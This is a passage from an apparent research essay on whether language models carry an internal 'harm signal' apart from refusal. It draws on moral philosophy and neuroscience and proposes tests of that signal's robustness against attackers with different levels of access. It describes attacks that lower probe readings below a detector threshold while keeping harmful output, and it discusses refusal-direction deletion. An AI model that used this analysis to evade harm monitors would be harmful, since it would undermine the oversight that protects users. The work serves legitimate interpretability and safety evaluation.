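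Models with the refusal direction deleted are a harder case. Kabir and Tiganj's Llama model complied with almost everything after the deletion, but its verdicts on harmful requests hardly changed. The philosopher Adina Roskies similarly argues that people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, reason normally about moral questions but don't reliably act on their answers. They also lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged material, which Roskies takes as a sign that the motivation is missing.

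Critics reply that the patients may use moral words only in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what other people call wrong. This objection is even stronger for a language model, which learned from people's writing about harm and was then trained on a company's rules. When it labels a request "harmful", it could be predicting how people would classify the request or what the rules forbid.

Externalism doesn't avoid this difficulty. It allows a judgement to exist without affecting behaviour, but then the state must count as a judgement of harm because of its content, which is what probes identify least well. Internalism at least suggests testing whether the state affects behaviour. On either view, a harm signal that never influences refusal could still be useful to someone monitoring the model.

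### Robust to which attacker, at what cost, by which reading

How robust the harm signal appears depends on the test. Slocum and colleagues saw this even with one false belief in one model. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. Implanted beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were generally the easiest to dislodge. The harm signal might likewise be harder to lower for bomb-making than for a borderline question about medication.

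To be useful, a claim about robustness has to include what the attacker can see and change. Someone who can only type prompts and read the replies has far fewer options than someone who can also see a probe's score. An attacker who can change the vectors for the input words has more options still, and one who can retrain the model has the most. A signal that withstands the first attacker may still fail against the others.

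It also has to include a cost. One cost is effort, such as the number of attempts or training examples. Another is the quality of the harmful answer, since an attack that lowers the harm signal by turning the answer into nonsense hasn't achieved much. For a given kind of attacker, researchers could report

*r*(*q*) = the lowest harm reading among attacks whose answers score at least *q* for harmfulness

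Suppose three attacks on the toy model produce answers that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for harmfulness, with harm readings of 7.0, 5.0 and 2.9. An attacker who needs a score of at least 0.8 can lower the reading to 5.0, just below the detector's threshold of 5.3. Lowering it to 2.9, about the level of a harmless request, requires accepting a score of 0.3. If *r*(*q*), the lowest reading attackers can reach with a score of at least *q*, stayed high for every useful answer against strong attackers, that would be evidence of robustness. A fall to the harmless level at *q* = 0.9 would mean that attackers could easily suppress the signal and still get a very harmful answer.

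The third thing to name is the reading, because an attack can defeat an old probe while a new one still works, or lower the signal in the prompt while it stays high in the answer. Calling the signal "suppressed" without saying which reading fell leaves out most of the result.

### One signal or several

The robust and untested explanations both assume that the model has one harm signal to attack. It might instead have several partly independent signals, such as ones for different kinds of harm, or separate ones for the request and the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly argue that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but no single internal representation of them. Human moral judgement may be similar. Rebecca Saxe, who led the brain stimulation research, told MIT News that moral judgement feels like one thing but is really a "hodgepodge of competing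 and conflicting judgments".

The three hypotheses make different predictions:

| Test | One robust judgement | One untested signal | Several partly independent signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary jailbreaks | Readings mostly stay high | Readings mostly stay high | Different attacks lower different readings |
| Attack aimed at one reading | It stays high, or the answer stops being harmful | It falls and the answer stays harmful | It falls and the answer can stay harmful |
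| Other readings during that attack | Stay high | Fall too | Some stay high |
| Attack aimed at all readings | Costs the attacker the harmful answer | Costs little more than attacking one | Usually costs more with each added reading |
| Steering with one harm direction | Changes verdicts on most kinds of harm | Could go either way | Changes verdicts on some kinds more than others |

An attack on one reading distinguishes the first two hypotheses well, but it can't show whether there is one untested signal or several. To find that out, researchers need to track the other readings during the same attack.

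A second reading that stays high after an attack doesn't prove there is a second signal, because the attack may have changed only one read-out of a single signal. If there are several signals, their readings should also make partly different mistakes, even without an attack. If two probes each miss 20% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4% of those requests. If they read the same signal, both could miss close to 20%. Each signal should also have its own effect when researchers steer the model with it.

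Some existing results fit a model with several harm signals better than a model with one. Zhao and colleagues' harm directions work best within their own category, and Chua and colleagues found attacks that left the signal low in the prompt and high in the answer. One general signal mixed with information about topic could also produce both results. The error test would help rule that out.

Having several signals of harm wouldn't necessarily make a model harder to attack than having one. If they all depended on the same early processing of the request, a single change there could lower all of them.
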